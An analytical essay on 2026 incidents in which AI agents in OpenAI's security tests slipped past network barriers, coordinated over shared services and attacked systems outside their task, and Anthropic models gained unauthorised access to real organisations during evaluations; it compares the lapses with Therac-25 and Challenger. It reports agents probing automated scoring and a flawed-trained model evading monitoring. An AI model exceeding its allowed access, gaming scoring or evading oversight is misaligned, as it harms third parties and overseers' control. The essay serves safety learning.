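OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signs could have led it to act sooner. Hindsight does make the alarm of 27 June look clearer than it was, since port scans and odd network traffic are common in a laboratory that tests hacking. But by 5 July OpenAI had discovered that its agents had taken over a service outside their assigned task, which was alarming even without knowing about Hugging Face.

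The repair of 5 and 6 July dealt with the weaknesses that staff had found, but agents found others within days. In this it resembles AECL's repair of the switches on the Therac-25. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the agents were communicating, or what that meant. As at NASA, the warning was weakened before it reached the decision-makers, or did not reach them at all.

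Several older principles would have helped. Many of the agents shared one set of login details, which violated least privilege and made it easier for them to communicate. The environment blocked direct internet access, but it contained shared services that agents could use to get around the block, which was a common-cause failure.

Weak barriers are especially dangerous when a company runs a very large number of tests. If a barrier stops an agent 9,999 times out of 10,000, the chance that at least one of 10,000 agents gets through is

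$$1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

If two independent barriers each let an agent through 1 time in 100, an agent will get through both about 1 time in 10,000. Most of the second barrier's benefit disappears if both barriers rely on the same service, or if an agent that gets through can tell the others how. OpenAI's agents could tell each other, so a calculation that treated each agent separately would have made the tests look much safer than they were.

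OpenAI also found that many of the tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Checking beforehand that each task has a solution would have removed much of the pressure on the barriers, and this check requires no knowledge of how a model works.

### How independent the investigation was

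OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the incident while its own investigation was still under way. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

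The researchers took no payment but accepted computing credits that they valued at about \$400,000. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when they needed more data. It also set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers write that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

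OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for the answers to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly a way to find out how the automatic scoring worked. The difference matters for designing the next test, because hiding the answers better would not remove an agent's reason to investigate the scoring.

The researchers' scope did not include the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's investigation process or its planned remedies. The public therefore has to rely largely on OpenAI for the history of the missed warnings, which is the part from which readers could learn the most about the organisation. The researchers also admit they knew that a harsh report might deter companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

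A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called for investigators with the access and editorial independence of the NTSB. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would need, among other things, to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The NTSB can investigate a crash without the airline's permission, but access to investigate AI incidents still depended on an invitation.

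### Anthropic checks its own tests

OpenAI made its agents' role public on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. The two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

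Irregular, an outside company, ran the test environment. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking the connection before the tests, watching the tests as they ran, or reading the records more thoroughly.

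It had generally reviewed only a sample of such records. That is a reasonable way to find common faults but a poor way to find rare ones. If Anthropic had read 1% of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including even one of the six would have been

$$1 - 0.99^{6} \approx 6\%.$$

The oldest of the models, Opus 4.7, carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic is encouraged by this, but it warns against reading much into three incidents that were not part of a controlled experiment.

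The search was a good example of learning from someone else's accident, as Frank Borger did when he checked his Therac-20. Anthropic also did some of what Cook and Woods call distancing. Its July post describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and lists several ways they differed from OpenAI's. The differences were real, since OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier and Anthropic's models went through an opening that nobody had closed.

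A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) no longer treated the incidents as mainly operational. By then the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that one of Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions in another test, this time with internet access that the testers had provided on purpose. Anthropic now blamed its models as well as its security, saying that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also wrote that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", a dependence that independent redundancy is meant to avoid.

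The missing checks are harder to excuse because Anthropic had spent the spring on security, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing development of most new features. It admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Staff applied the principle where they thought the company was exposed, but not to a supposedly fictional exercise on someone else's computers, which looked harmless.

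### Changes after the summer

Both companies published lists of changes at the end of August. Some were already in force, and others were still plans.

| | OpenAI, 26 August | Anthropic, 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Risky code must run in sealed virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network control; work on the shared services continues | Its own riskiest security tests now run under stronger isolation; some training environments remain paused |
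| Monitoring | Expanding systems that read a model's reasoning and actions, with a goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes | A filter now blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Power to stop | Staff on call can end an experiment; tools to halt a type of test across the company are in development | The filter stops the test without waiting for a person |
| Repeated checks | Developing tools that use its own models to attack its defences regularly | Outside testers must confirm before every test that the environment is sealed |

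OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its methods by studying this incident, and a detector usually does well on the case that inspired it. Its performance on an unfamiliar kind of failure would be better evidence of how well it works. OpenAI also found that the standard instructions and controls in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. The company therefore already had a partial remedy, although its engineers had a reason to leave out some of those controls when measuring what a model could do at its worst.

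Better barriers do not reduce an agent's tendency to look for a way past them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think stronger security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. Inherently safe design would mean removing that tendency in training. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or for probing systems they had no legitimate reason to access, and that such behaviour became more common as training continued.

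Anthropic had found faults of this kind before the incidents. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and set aside more than 10% of the environments for repair. To test how much such faults matter, it later trained a model on 80 environments where it knew cheating was possible. In simulations, this model attacked systems outside its task and tried to evade monitoring. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly. The experiment is good evidence that flawed training can cause this behaviour, though Anthropic does not claim it is the only cause.

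Some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed the automatic warnings about them as false alarms. Anthropic says it is tightening the rules for dismissing such warnings.

### The pauses of the autumn

Despite the August changes, one of OpenAI's agents in training got past a network restriction again on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had announced a wider pause in training and testing its most capable models with tools, although press accounts differ on which incident prompted it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) then reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given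 during internal safety tests.

The repeat shows that the containment was still imperfect. But OpenAI dealt with the repeat within days, whereas almost eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access in May and the decision to stop the tests in July. Shelving a finished model also means giving up far more than endorsing a principle does.

In November, Anthropic delayed its next AI model, though no accident had prompted it to. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed the start of training by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and said it had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the decision did not stem from any incident or credible concern about one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve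 safety* adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in its research on future ones.

Six weeks is a long delay in the AI industry, enough to use up nearly half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share price rose, although investors might have punished the delay, particularly as the company had been listed for less than two weeks. One day's trading is thin evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but it does not support the idea that such a delay is too costly for a listed company.

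In February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, yet by the end of the year it had paused security tests, parts of its training and the start of a new model. This time its conduct was more cautious than its written policy. That is welcome, but a voluntary delay gives outsiders no standard to apply next time. Under the old policy, critics could at least ask whether the conditions for a pause had been met. Now Anthropic decides when to wait and for how long, and its next decision may depend on how close its rivals are.

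*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, argues that the size of the risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. It proposes laws that would require companies to assess the risks before training a new model or using it internally, and would let regulators block either step. The laws would also give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. In September, Amodei had promised to admit such evaluators to Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said OpenAI would do the same. METR's visits to OpenAI that summer suggest checking how long evaluators stay under these arrangements, who decides what they may examine, and who can edit what they publish.

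In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz calls the standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". He objects that the company encourages its rivals both to race towards more powerful AI and to be careful.

### Learning, or waiting for an accident?

The events of 2026 support two different judgements of the industry. The favourable one is that the companies learned quickly. AECL had denied knowing of similar cases, whereas Anthropic started looking for its own failures two days after OpenAI disclosed one, and then published incidents that the victims had not noticed. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work, described their mistakes in detail and changed their designs within weeks. The industries that built boilers, trains and aircraft rarely responded to an early warning so fast, and so far nobody appears to have been physically hurt.

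On the less favourable view, the companies had known about these precautions for years and waited for an accident before applying them. Security engineers have recommended least privilege since 1975. OpenAI concludes in its report that least privilege and isolation "remain as vital as ever" and that independent controls should back each other up. Any of its security staff could have reached these conclusions in 2025. Some of the omissions are very hard to defend by Hand's reasonable-care test. Checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet takes so little time that even a small chance of breaking into a stranger's computers would justify the check.

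The second view looks somewhat stronger in hindsight than it is. Few people had expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves through a service meant for installing software, and OpenAI's engineers did not know about the flaws that its agents exploited. That is a fair excuse for the first escape but a less persuasive one for the tests that OpenAI resumed on 7 July. It does not apply to the open connection that Anthropic and its partner failed to check.

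The two views mostly describe different stages. The companies moved quickly once an accident had become public. Before that, staff who saw something strange treated it as a fault to repair while the work continued, much as NASA's managers had treated the damaged O-rings. Under one of OpenAI's new rules, which addresses this problem, teams that receive a severe alert are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The people who want to continue therefore have to show that the alarm is false, which reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before Challenger's launch. Whether the rule lasts will probably depend on how many false alarms there are, because staff can tire of them just as users tire of approval requests.
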